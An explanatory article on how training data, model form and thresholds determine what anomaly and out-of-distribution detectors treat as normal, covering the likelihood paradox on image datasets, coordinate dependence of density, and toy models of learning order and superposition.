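# How training data shapes what a model treats as normal, unusual or important

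## What does it mean for a model to treat something as normal?

Anomaly detection is the part of statistics and machine learning concerned with finding observations that depart from the usual pattern in a dataset. Banks use it on card payments, network operators on login attempts, and factories on machine readings. It uses models, which are mathematical functions with adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets by fitting the function to examples. The fitted function, rather than a written definition, determines what a normal payment looks like, and it depends on which payments were used to fit it.

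The same dependence exists in models that were not built to detect anomalies. An image classifier labels some pictures with high confidence and others with low confidence. A language model, which assigns probabilities to text, gives some sentences a much higher probability than others. The training distribution, which is the pattern of frequencies and combinations in the training examples, has a large effect on these differences. Combinations matter because large purchases and purchases at three in the morning may each be common even if large purchases at three in the morning are not. The form of the model and the objective that training optimised also matter, as does the cutoff someone picks when they want a yes-or-no answer. Most of the research on the subject is about how much each of these contributes.

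### Typical, unusual, important

The word "normal" runs together properties that come apart once a model has to compute them.

An input is typical if it has a high probability under the training distribution. For a continuous quantity, any exact value has probability zero, so statisticians use density, the probability per unit of volume at a point (per degree, for a temperature). Suppose an engineer records the temperatures of healthy electric motors through one winter, and the readings follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The density at 60 is about 0.2 per degree, so about a fifth of the readings fall within half a degree of 60. At 66 it is about 0.002. The negative logarithm of the density is often more convenient, and Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026), in *When lookout sees crackle*, call it the surprisal. With natural logarithms, the surprisal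 is 1.6 at 60 degrees, 6.1 at 66 and 14.1 at 70, rising as the density falls. Text comes in discrete units, so its surprisal can be calculated from the probability itself. For example, a word that a language model gives a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9.

Calling an input unusual also requires someone to decide how improbable it must be. A detector gives each input an anomaly score, which is higher for inputs the model treats as stranger, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies in terms of density. If p⁺ is the density of normal behaviour, the anomalies are all the points x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where τ is a threshold low enough that normal behaviour seldom produces such points. In practice nobody knows p⁺, so the model has to estimate it from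 examples that people assume to be normal.

Hyndman and colleagues note that "anomaly" has no broadly accepted definition, and they offer one that makes the human choice explicit. An observation is anomalous if the probability that a new draw from the distribution would have an equal or lower density is below a chosen threshold, α. The rule therefore flags a share α of the data even when nothing is wrong. A common rule of thumb flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean, which for the winter motors is below 54 degrees or above 66. That corresponds to an α of about 0.27 per cent, or one healthy reading in 370. A sensor that reports every minute would raise about four false alarms a day on a healthy motor.

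Thresholds in working systems are often chosen by experiment, with no deeper justification. The detector in *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) measures how badly a neural network rebuilds a stretch of recorded movement and flags the stretch when the error exceeds the training average by five standard deviations, a multiple its designers chose empirically. The right threshold depends on how much harm missed cases and false alarms do. Ruff and colleagues note that a larger α, which allows more false alarms, suits medical diagnosis or fraud detection, where missing a case is serious, while a smaller one suits continuous monitoring, where false alarms pile up.

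Because the threshold can be adjusted, researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a detector that ranks every anomaly above every normal case. The name refers to the area under a curve that plots detected anomalies against false alarms as the threshold changes, which equals this probability. Since AUROC measures only the ranking, a detector can have a good AUROC and still use a terrible threshold.

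In the remaining sense of the word, a difference between inputs is "important" to a model if the model's representation keeps it. A neural network turns each input into a list of internal numbers, its representation, and computes everything else from that, so only differences kept there can affect the output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that learned only to tell trucks from cars. Nothing in that task rewards it for encoding what distinguishes a dog from a vehicle, and if a dog happens to have the features it uses to tell trucks from cars, it may confidently label the dog a truck. Keeping too much can also cause trouble. Ruff and colleagues illustrate that a white cat can be closer in raw pixel values to a white dog than to other cats, so pixel similarity is the wrong measure for detecting the dog.

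How common something is in training data and how well a model encodes it are separate questions, and neither determines how much it matters to people. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from road vehicles in which common scenes are massively over-represented and safety-critical ones are sparse. A child running into the road is rare in such data, and a model trained on it might encode the child well or poorly, but the child's importance doesn't depend on either.

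### A rare case or a foreign one

An input with a high score may be a rare draw from the same distribution as the training examples, like the one healthy motor reading in 370. Or it may come from a different distribution, in which case it is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. Ruff and colleagues explain the difference with cats. If the normal class is cats, a dog comes from another distribution, while a LaPerm, an uncommon breed with a curly coat, is an improbable draw from the same one. A newly created breed is a third case, because the distribution of cats has itself changed. Some writers would call the dog an anomaly, the LaPerm an outlier and the new breed a novelty. Ruff and colleagues don't separate the terms, because they consider the methods for detecting all three essentially the same.

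A score computed from the input alone can't establish whether that input is out of distribution, because that depends on where the input came from. Li and colleagues stress that a point in a low-density region need not indicate any shift in distribution. An input from a different source can also receive a score that looks normal. For example, a broken thermometer stuck at 60 degrees sends readings unrelated to any motor's temperature, yet each one gets the lowest surprisal that the winter curve can give.

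Research on inputs from outside the training distribution distinguishes new kinds of things from familiar things seen under different conditions. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each. If a vision system sees a bicycle and its training categories didn't include bicycles, that is semantic shift. If it trained on daytime pictures and sees its usual categories at night, that is covariate shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines the two formally, with X for the input and Y for its label. Covariate shift changes the distribution of X but not that of Y, while semantic shift changes the distribution of Y and, as a result, that of X.

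The distinction matters because people usually want opposite behaviour in the two cases. A classifier should not label the bicycle, because it has no correct label to give. It should normally still label the night-time street correctly, and a detector that flags every dark picture is a nuisance. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions. In medical imaging, a hospital may prefer a system that rejects any image unlike its training images, even if it shows a familiar disease. So whether an unfamiliar input should count as abnormal depends partly on what the system is for, which training data does not record.

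### Adding the summer

The winter motors show that both the data and the model determine what gets flagged. The engineer's three-deviation rule flags a reading of 70 degrees because it is five standard deviations above the winter mean. But healthy motors run at about 70 all day in July, so the rule would flag them. This is an example of covariate shift. *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (Mou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists seasonal temperature changes among the reasons industrial detectors come to flag healthy machines.

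The obvious fix is to collect summer data. Suppose the engineer adds as many summer readings as there are winter ones, centred on 70 with the same standard deviation of 2, and fits one bell curve to all the readings. The pooled mean is 65. The pooled variance is the variance within each season (4) plus the squared distance of each season's mean from the pooled mean (25), which gives 29 and a standard deviation of about 5.4. A reading of 70 is now less than one standard deviation from the mean, so it passes. The type of model and the rule are the same as before, and only the data has changed the result.

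However, the refitted model rates 65 degrees as the most normal motor temperature, because a bell curve is highest at its mean, even though hardly any motor runs at 65. In the combined data, about one reading in a hundred falls within half a degree of 65, compared with about ten in a hundred within half a degree of 70. The rule has also become very lax, since three standard deviations either side of 65 cover about 49 to 81 degrees. It accepts a motor at 80 in July, which is as far above the summer mean as 70 was above the winter mean.

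The engineer can avoid this by fitting a curve with two peaks, a mixture of two bell curves, one for each season. Ruff and colleagues mention this type of model as a way to represent the typical states of a machine in predictive maintenance. The surprisals of four readings under each model are as follows.

| Reading | Winter data, one peak | Both seasons, one peak | Both seasons, two peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
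| 60° | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 65° | 4.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 70° | 14.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 80° | 51.6 | 6.5 | 14.8 |

The last two columns use the same data but rank 65 and 70 in opposite orders of normality. The only difference is the shape of curve the modeler chose to fit. If a worn bearing held motors at exactly 65 degrees, the one-peaked model would score every faulty reading below practically every healthy one, for an AUROC of 0, while the two-peaked model would reach about 0.99.

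Even with the two-peaked model, what gets flagged depends on the threshold. About 1.4 per cent of healthy readings under that curve have a density as low as that at 65 degrees, so the detector flags 65 if α is 5 per cent but not if α is 1 per cent. The model also passes 70 degrees in January, when such a reading might well mean trouble, because normal temperatures depend on the season and neither pooled model takes the date as an input. Data more complicated than a single temperature involves many more such choices, and the training distribution alone does not determine where the boundary falls.

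### Ways of learning what is normal

All the motor models above are density models, which estimate how probability is spread over the possible inputs and score an input as more unusual when less probability lies near it. A reconstruction model learns to compress and rebuild normal examples, and uses the reconstruction error as the score, because compression learned from normal examples should work poorly on others. One-class methods draw a boundary around the training examples without estimating density, for example by finding the smallest ball that contains nearly all of them. Classifier-confidence methods use a model that already sorts inputs into known classes, and treat a low probability for its best guess as a sign that the input comes from outside the training distribution. Li and colleagues object to this last approach on principle, because uncertainty about which label fits differs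 from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution.

Language models are closest to the density models, because they assign a probability to every continuation of a text. Developers first pre-train the model on a large and broad body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. They then turn this text predictor into an assistant by post-training it on example answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and rewards for completing tasks. Pre-training therefore makes the model's probabilities reflect how often things appear in writing, and post-training shifts them towards answers that raters prefer or reward rules score highly.

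## Does the training distribution by itself settle what is anomalous?

The engineer who modelled motor temperatures had a limited set of readings and had to guess the shape of the curve behind them. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that no amount of data would remove the disagreements between models. They imagine a detector that uses the exact density of normal behaviour rather than an estimate, and show that this density still doesn't determine the boundary between normal and anomalous.

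### Which 95 per cent?

A region of normal behaviour should contain most of the probability, say 95 per cent, but infinitely many regions contain that much. For the winter motors, which average 60 degrees, they include the range from 56.1 to 63.9 degrees, everything below 63.3 degrees, and everything above 56.7. They also include all temperatures except those between 59.87 and 60.13, although a detector that used this region would flag motors for running at the average temperature. Each of these regions produces false alarms on one healthy reading in twenty.

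A density threshold selects the range from 56.1 to 63.9, the smallest region that holds the required probability. The size of a region depends on the scale used to record the data, so choosing the smallest one is not neutral.

### The same tubes on different scales

Suppose a factory makes tubes with radii between 0 and 1 millimetre, and the probability density of the radius x is 2x, so wider tubes are more common. The density is 1.8 at a radius of 0.9 and 0.4 at a radius of 0.2. A detector that flags the 5 per cent of tubes with the lowest density will flag those with a radius below about 0.22, including one with a radius of 0.2.

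Another inspector tests the same tubes by pushing liquid through them at a fixed pressure. In smooth flow, the amount that passes grows with the fourth power of the radius, so this inspector records z = x⁴, the flow as a share of what a 1-millimetre tube lets through. No information has gone missing, since the fourth root of the flow gives back the radius. But the density is different, and the change-of-variables formula says by how much:

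p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |dz/dx|

The derivative dz/dx measures how much the new scale stretches the neighbourhood of x. Stretching spreads the same probability over more space, so it lowers the density, and squeezing raises it. (With several measurements per input, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces dz/dx.) Here dz/dx is 4x³, so the new density is 2x/(4x³), or 1/(2x²). This is about 0.62 for the 0.9 tube and 12.5 for the 0.2 tube, so the 0.2 tube now has the higher density. Under the same 5 per cent rule, the inspector who measures flow passes the 0.2 tube and flags tubes wider than about 0.975. If someone instead records x², which is proportional to the tube's cross-sectional area, the density is exactly 1 everywhere and no tube is more normal than any other.

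Many changes of scale, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which divides every density by 1.8, leave the order of the densities unchanged. The order can change only when some parts of the scale are stretched more than others, but analysts routinely use transformations that do this. For example, a bank may model payments in pounds or in logarithms of pounds. If the natural logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the median payment is £20, the density is highest at £20 on the logarithmic scale but at about £7.36 in pounds.

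Le Lan and Dinh prove that the choice of coordinates can change densities almost without limit. Under weak assumptions, an invertible change of coordinates can make any continuous distribution uniform. A change of coordinates can also make density match nearly any chosen ranking of the inputs, while altering only one of the numbers that make up each input. Even if the overall distribution must stay exactly the same, in two or more dimensions there is always a change of coordinates that swaps the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier.

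The argument relies on a principle that a reader could reject. Le Lan and Dinh hold that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, whether an object counts as anomalous should not depend on which invertible description of it someone recorded. They compare this with classification, where a perfect rule for telling cats from dogs in one format can be translated into a perfect rule for any other format that keeps the same information. An opponent could reply that some coordinates are more sensible than others, and that nobody uses the contrived ones in the proofs. This reply is partly right, because the proofs rule out a guarantee and don't show that familiar coordinates work badly. But someone would still have to judge which coordinates are sensible, which can't be determined from the density.

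Le Lan and Dinh add that familiar coordinates are often by-products of engineering. Camera sensors, image processing and downsampling all affect pixel values, and nobody designed them to make density a good measure of normality. In one of their examples, an image is almost entirely near-black, with a few white pixels that look like the anomalies. The near-black pixels are about a thousand times as common, but they also cover a thousand times as much of the colour space, so both groups have a density of about 0.001. The only pixels with a lower density are a few in one particular dark grey, which a viewer would hardly notice.

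### The missing half of the comparison

Li and colleagues explain that settling the question requires the ratio p(x | other source) / p(x), which Bayes' rule uses to find the probability that an input x came from some other source. p(x) alone gives only the denominator. The ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of scale divides both densities by the same factor. Suppose a faulty machine makes tubes whose radii are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The ratio is then 2.5 for the 0.2 tube and 0.56 for the 0.9 tube, whether the inspector records radius or flow.

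Someone still has to specify how the anomalies are distributed. Scoring by density alone amounts to assuming that they are spread evenly over whatever scale is in use, an interpretation that Le Lan and Dinh trace to Christopher Bishop's work on novelty detection. The inspector who measures radius has tacitly assumed that the radii of bad tubes are evenly spread, and the one who measures flow has assumed the same about their flows. They disagree about the 0.2 tube because these assumptions differ.

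A more accurate density estimate can make a detector worse. In an example from Li and colleagues, normal readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and anomalies follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring by the exact density of the normal readings gives an AUROC of about 0.86. If the fitted curve is moved far to the left, it fits the normal readings very poorly, but the AUROC rises to about 0.92. This is because the misplaced curve gives higher readings lower densities, and the anomalies tend to be higher than the normal readings.

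### The densest point is not a typical one

When inputs consist of many numbers, the region of highest density can also contain almost no samples. Take 1,000 independent measurements, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The densest point is the centre, where every measurement is 0. But each squared measurement averages 1, so the squared distance from the centre averages 1,000 and the distance is typically about 31.6. It varies so little that practically all samples lie between 29 and 34 from the centre. The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a typical sample, but there is so little volume near the centre that samples practically never fall there.

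Statisticians call the region where samples usually fall the typical set. An input belongs to it if its surprisal is close to the distribution's entropy, which is the average surprisal of the distribution's own samples. In the example the entropy is about 1,419 (with natural logarithms), and the surprisal of a sample is usually within a few dozen of that, while the centre has a surprisal of only 919. A typicality test therefore flags inputs whose surprisal is unusually low or unusually high. It would flag the centre, which a density test would rate as the most normal input.

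The typicality test doesn't settle the boundary either. An input whose first measurement is 31.6 and whose other 999 are all 0 has the same surprisal as a typical sample, so it passes, although a measurement 31.6 standard deviations from its mean should count as anomalous. The test also depends on the choice of coordinates, because it computes its scores from the density. After a change of coordinates that makes the distribution flat, every input has exactly the average surprisal, so every input passes.

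The coordinate argument applies only to inputs that vary continuously. Discrete values have probabilities that don't change when the values are relabelled. But the most probable value can still be atypical. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most probable result of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails, but a run with no tails turns up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Discrete inputs also have a problem similar to the coordinate one. Le Lan and Dinh point out that people decide which inputs to count as the same, for instance when they choose how to divide text into tokens, and different divisions give different probabilities.

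### House numbers and photographs

Researchers encountered these problems in practice before they had a general argument. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested models that learn the density of images. Their main experiments used flow models, which are neural networks that learn an invertible change of coordinates from images to a simple bell curve in many dimensions. The change-of-variables formula gives the density of any image, which researchers in this field call its likelihood. Pixel values are whole numbers, so the team added a little noise to treat them as continuous.

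"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" reports a test of Glow, a flow model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks. The test compared the model's surprisal on unseen CIFAR-10 photographs with its surprisal on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Averaged over the 3,072 numbers that make up each image, surprisal was 3.46 bits for the CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 bits for the house numbers, so the model rated the house numbers as more normal than the kind of image it had learned from. Over a whole image the difference is about 3,300 bits, and each bit less of surprisal doubles the probability density the model assigns.

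The result held for two other types of model and throughout training, and averaging five separately trained flow models didn't remove it. A model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, so the result did not hold in reverse. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits.

Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's house numbers vary less around them, so they fall nearer the dense middle of CIFAR-10's distribution. The researchers also found that reducing an image's contrast raised its likelihood. Their supporting calculation is approximate and covers a restricted kind of flow model, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce. Suppose normal inputs are sets of independent measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and anomalies have the same mean but a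 standard deviation of 0.8. Even with the exact density, the AUROC is 0.43 for one measurement and about 0.01 for a hundred. Each measurement of an anomaly is on average slightly closer to the mean than that of a normal input, and these differences add up across measurements.

### Competing explanations

Later researchers offered several accounts of this likelihood paradox. One group attributes it to the simplicity of the anomalous images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, describe work by Serrà and others that used the size of a compressed image file as a measure of complexity and found that simpler images get higher likelihoods. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem put a related idea into a formula. If P is the distribution of normal inputs, Q that of the anomalies and M the model, then

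average log-density of normal inputs − average log-density of anomalies = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is the entropy. KL(Q‖M) is the extra surprisal that anomalies have under M compared with their own distribution, and KL(P‖M) is the same quantity for normal inputs. KL(P‖M) is zero for a perfect model, but the difference is still negative if the normal data have enough extra entropy. If the standard deviation is 1 for normal inputs and 0.8 for anomalies, the normal inputs have 0.223 more entropy per measurement, while KL(Q‖M) is only 0.043. The anomalies' average surprisal is therefore 0.18 lower per measurement.

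In *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) emphasise the directions in which normal data barely vary. The likelihood under a bell curve depends on the size of each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction, so tiny deviations in a low-variance direction can outweigh a large change elsewhere. In images, these directions may carry little or no information about the overall scene. A flow model can therefore give a high likelihood to an image with the right fine texture but the wrong content.

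Others blame the architecture, the way a network is wired. Kim and colleagues report that Kirichenko and others traced the problem to flow models learning correlations between neighbouring pixels at the expense of what the image shows. Changing the architecture helped in some cases. A comparison across papers also suggests that details of the model matter. Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow, after training on FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), gave a higher average likelihood to the handwritten digits of MNIST than to clothing. But Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the same pair with a different flow model and resized images, and their plain likelihood score reached an AUROC of 0.88.

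The sharpest disagreement is over estimation error. One argument is that if no house number could occur among the photographs, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, so any high likelihood would be an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest bell-curve noise in the pixels makes the two distributions overlap, so the densities needn't be zero. They think the choice of representation is enough to explain the high likelihoods. Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so it's uncertain how much of the CIFAR-10 result comes from estimation error. But the example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.8 produces the reversal without any estimation error, so better estimation can't always prevent it.

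### Remedies that depend on the anomaly

Kim and Yoon tested the entropy explanation by adding random noise to the house numbers but not to the photographs. The AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose from very low to nearly 1 when the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels. So little noise hardly changes what an image shows, so the result supports the view that fine-grained variation drives the likelihood. Adding noise this way can't be used to detect anomalies, because it requires knowing in advance which images are the house numbers.

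They also compared several remedies on ten pairs of image collections. The complexity method corrects the likelihood for how well an image compresses, and the likelihood ratio compares the flow model with a second model. One typicality test uses the image's distance from the centre of a bell curve after the flow has mapped it there, and the other uses the surprisal of the image itself. The table below gives AUROC values for four of the pairs, with the normal collection named first.

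| Score, from Kim and Yoon | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CelebA (faces) | MNIST / FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.997 | 0.635 | 0.979 |
| Complexity | 0.794 | 0.991 | 0.625 | 0.341 |
| Typicality (distance) | 0.934 | 0.990 | 0.378 | 0.006 |
| Typicality (surprisal) | 0.887 | 0.994 | 0.363 | 0.969 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.964 | 0.702 | 0.087 |

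All four remedies fix the well-known failure, but each does worse than chance on at least one other pair. We would expect this if each remedy relies on an implicit assumption about how anomalies differ from normal images.

Kim and Yoon's own method did well on all ten pairs. It compares a test image with the training images using a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The less similar the image is to its closest match, the more noise the method adds to it before computing the likelihood. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC rose to 0.992. However, the similarity score alone reached 0.995, and replacing the image entirely with noise of the chosen strength gave 0.994. Most of the separation on this pair therefore comes from features learned from ImageNet, not from the density model's own training data.

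For discrete data, Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, record the probabilities a model gives to many subsets of an input's variables, rather than only the single total used in likelihood scoring. They report better detection than with the total alone on tabular data and MNIST digits, but their test works on whole batches of inputs and can't determine whether a particular input is odd.

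### When density works

Density is still a good anomaly score for many ordinary datasets. Kim and colleagues tested a simple flow model on the 47 tables in ADBench, a public benchmark, where each row is a case and each column is a measurement or category. They trained it on half of the normal rows, tested it on the remaining normal rows and all the anomalies, and compared it with 13 other detectors. The flow model had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, while the next best detector had 0.836. It scored below 0.5, the level expected from guessing, on only one table, yeast, where it scored 0.465 and eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5.

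Kim and colleagues also propose a formal test for the paradox. A table meets it if most rival detectors beat the likelihood score and each of those does so by a clear margin. None of the 47 tables met this condition at any margin they considered meaningful. The test is lenient towards the flow model, because a single rival with a tiny lead is enough to rule out the paradox, so the count of tables with an AUROC below 0.5 is better evidence. Another reason for caution is that they tuned every method by its average AUROC across all the tables, which requires labelled anomalies that many users won't have.

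They offer two reasons why tables are easier than images. The first is that most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so small errors in the wrong direction have less chance to accumulate. To check this, they reduced images to fewer and fewer components. With CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories) as normal and SVHN as anomalous, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. That is still worse than guessing, so low dimension reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. With SVHN as normal and CIFAR-100 as anomalous, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.86.

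Their other reason is that table columns are less tightly related than neighbouring pixels. They estimated how many independent directions each dataset varies in and divided by the number of columns or pixel values. The ratio was at most 2 per cent for four standard image collections, compared with 70 per cent for the magicgamma table and 42 per cent for the satellite table. These ratios are estimates, and their link to detection is a correlation across datasets, but the pattern fits the account of low-variance directions in images.

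The success on tables therefore depends on conditions that happen to hold there. People have usually chosen meaningful columns, on scales where an unusual case lands far from the others. There are few enough columns that a slight lack of variation doesn't dominate the score. The anomalies must also be more scattered than the normal cases, or at least fall outside the regions where normal cases concentrate. The winter motors meet these conditions if the likely fault is a worn bearing that overheats, but not if it is a thermometer stuck at 60 degrees. A record of healthy motors contains no information about which fault is more common, though an engineer may know from experience.

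## How does training decide which differences matter?

Density works well on many tables because people have already chosen meaningful columns. A neural network has to produce its own equivalent of columns in its representation. Whether a difference survives in that representation depends on how often it occurs in the training data, what larger patterns it belongs to, how much capacity the network has, and what the training task rewards.

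### Broad distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly what a very simple network learns and when. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as flying. It is a deep linear network with two layers of adjustable weights, and it only multiplies and adds. Training starts with weights near zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared error of the predictions.

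The order of learning follows from the singular value decomposition of the data, which splits a table of items and properties into separate distinctions. Each distinction links a contrast between items to the properties that vary with it. Its strength, called its singular value, is larger the more of the table it accounts for. For example, a table might describe a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The contrast between animals and plants has a strength of about 1.73, while the contrast between canary and salmon has a strength of 1. Each item appears equally often, so the difference in strength comes from which items share which properties.

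If s is the strength of a distinction and a(t) is how much of it the network has learned by time t, then

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a₀ is the tiny amount present at the start, and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The curve is nearly flat at first, then rises steeply and levels off at s. Its slope is 2a(s − a)/τ. The factor s − a is the remaining error. The factor a appears because the signal that adjusts each layer passes through the other layer's weights, so a distinction that both layers barely represent grows very slowly. While a is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, so stronger distinctions grow faster from the start.

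A distinction of strength s that starts at a small value ε comes within ε of full strength after about (τ/s) ln(s/ε). With ε = 0.01, a distinction of strength 4 takes about 1.5τ and one of strength 1 takes about 4.6τ. The weaker distinction takes about 3 times as long, rather than 4, because the stronger one has further to rise. The table shows the approximate percentage of its final value that each distinction has reached at four points in training, and also covers a network with a single layer of weights.

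| Time | Strength 4, two layers | Strength 1, two layers | Either strength, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5τ | 12 | 3 | 40 |
| 1τ | 88 | 7 | 63 |
| 1.5τ | over 99 | 17 | 78 |
| 3τ | 100 | 80 | 95 |

The one-layer network can represent every function that the two-layer network can, and after unlimited training the two make the same predictions. But the one-layer network learns both distinctions at the same pace, whereas the two-layer network first learns the one that is stronger in the data. If training stops at 1τ, the two-layer network has learned most of the strong distinction and hardly any of the weak one, although both were in the data from the start.

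Once a half-trained network has learned to separate animals from plants but not birds from fish, it mistakenly predicts the properties of an average animal for both the canary and the salmon. In the example, its prediction that a salmon flies rises to about 0.5 before falling back to 0. Saxe and colleagues prove that this temporary rise never happens in the one-layer network.

The same mathematics defines an item's typicality for a distinction as its position along that distinction, which is a weighted sum of its properties. A sparrow is a more typical bird than a penguin because it has more of the heavily weighted properties, such as flying. The weights come from the whole table, so adding other items can change how typical a sparrow is.

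Some categories are too faint for the network to learn at all. Suppose that K_o items share K_f features, each of which is present with probability p, while the rest of the table is noise in which any feature is present with probability q. If there are N_o items and N_f features altogether, Saxe and colleagues find that learning depends on a single quantity, which they call coherence:

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

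If a category's coherence C is 1 or less, the network does not learn it. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the bracket equals 1. A category of 40 items that share 40 features then has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 items that share 30 features has a coherence of only 0.71, so the network cannot distinguish it from noise. A category of 20 items that share 80 features also has a coherence of 1.26, so a category can be half as common and just as learnable if its members share twice as many features.

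These results are exact only for linear networks that start with very small weights and receive uncorrelated inputs. But the predicted order matches an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and individual species last. The formulas for timing and coherence are not estimates for large models.

### Competition for space

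A network may meet far more properties than it has internal numbers to record them with. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied what happens then, using small networks that compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and try to rebuild the list. Each feature is usually absent (zero) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance, I, which the researchers chose and which multiplies its error in the training objective:

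L = Σ I_i (x_i − x_i′)²

In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of different importance with only two internal numbers. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important one number each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, stored as two pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues use the term superposition for storing more features than there are numbers. Superposition causes interference, because the presence of one feature looks like the weak presence of others. The network can remove some of the interference because its last step, a function called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

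The trade-off is easy to calculate when a network has one internal number to represent two equally important features, each present with probability p. If the network drops one feature and always guesses its average value, the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores the two in opposite directions, errors occur only when both are present, and the expected squared error is p²/3. For features that are always present, dropping one gives an error of 0.08 and storing both gives 0.33. For features present a tenth of the time, the errors are 0.031 and 0.003. Storing both gives less error when p is below 0.57, or below 0.16 if the extra feature is a tenth as important as the other. Elhage and colleagues found similarly sudden switches in the networks they trained.

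Rarity helps here because rare features seldom collide. With two features and one internal number, making only the extra feature rarer reduces the error from dropping it and the error from collisions by nearly the same proportion, so it hardly affects whether the model drops the feature. The result can differ when more features compete. Elhage and colleagues tested five features with two internal numbers and made one feature rarer than the other four. The pentagon formed by the features stretched at first, then collapsed into two opposite pairs that left the rare feature out. Importance was set by hand in these experiments, so they don't show where it comes from in a real network. The researchers suggest that it corresponds to how much a feature reduces the training loss. For example, a floppy ear detector is valuable to a network trained on ImageNet because telling dog breeds apart is a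 large part of the task.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. One difficulty is that researchers know a toy network's true features because they chose them, but have to estimate those of a large model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes measuring superposition with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation using a few features from a large set. It tests the method on the same kind of toy model, where features again share dimensions more as they become sparser.

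### What labels leave out

In a classifier, the labels determine which features reduce the loss. Li and colleagues trained a network to 95 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its representations could be used to recognise dogs as outside those three classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The representations of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, because the task never required the network to tell them apart.

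The score in this test was the Mahalanobis distance. It uses the average representation μ of each training class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the representations usually vary around those averages and in which directions. For an input with representation h, the squared distance to a class is

(h − μ) Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)ᵀ

and the anomaly score is the value for the nearest class. A deviation of 2 adds 4 to the score in a direction where the usual spread is 1, but 400 in a direction where the spread is 0.1. If a dog lands among the cats, the distance is small whatever the spread.

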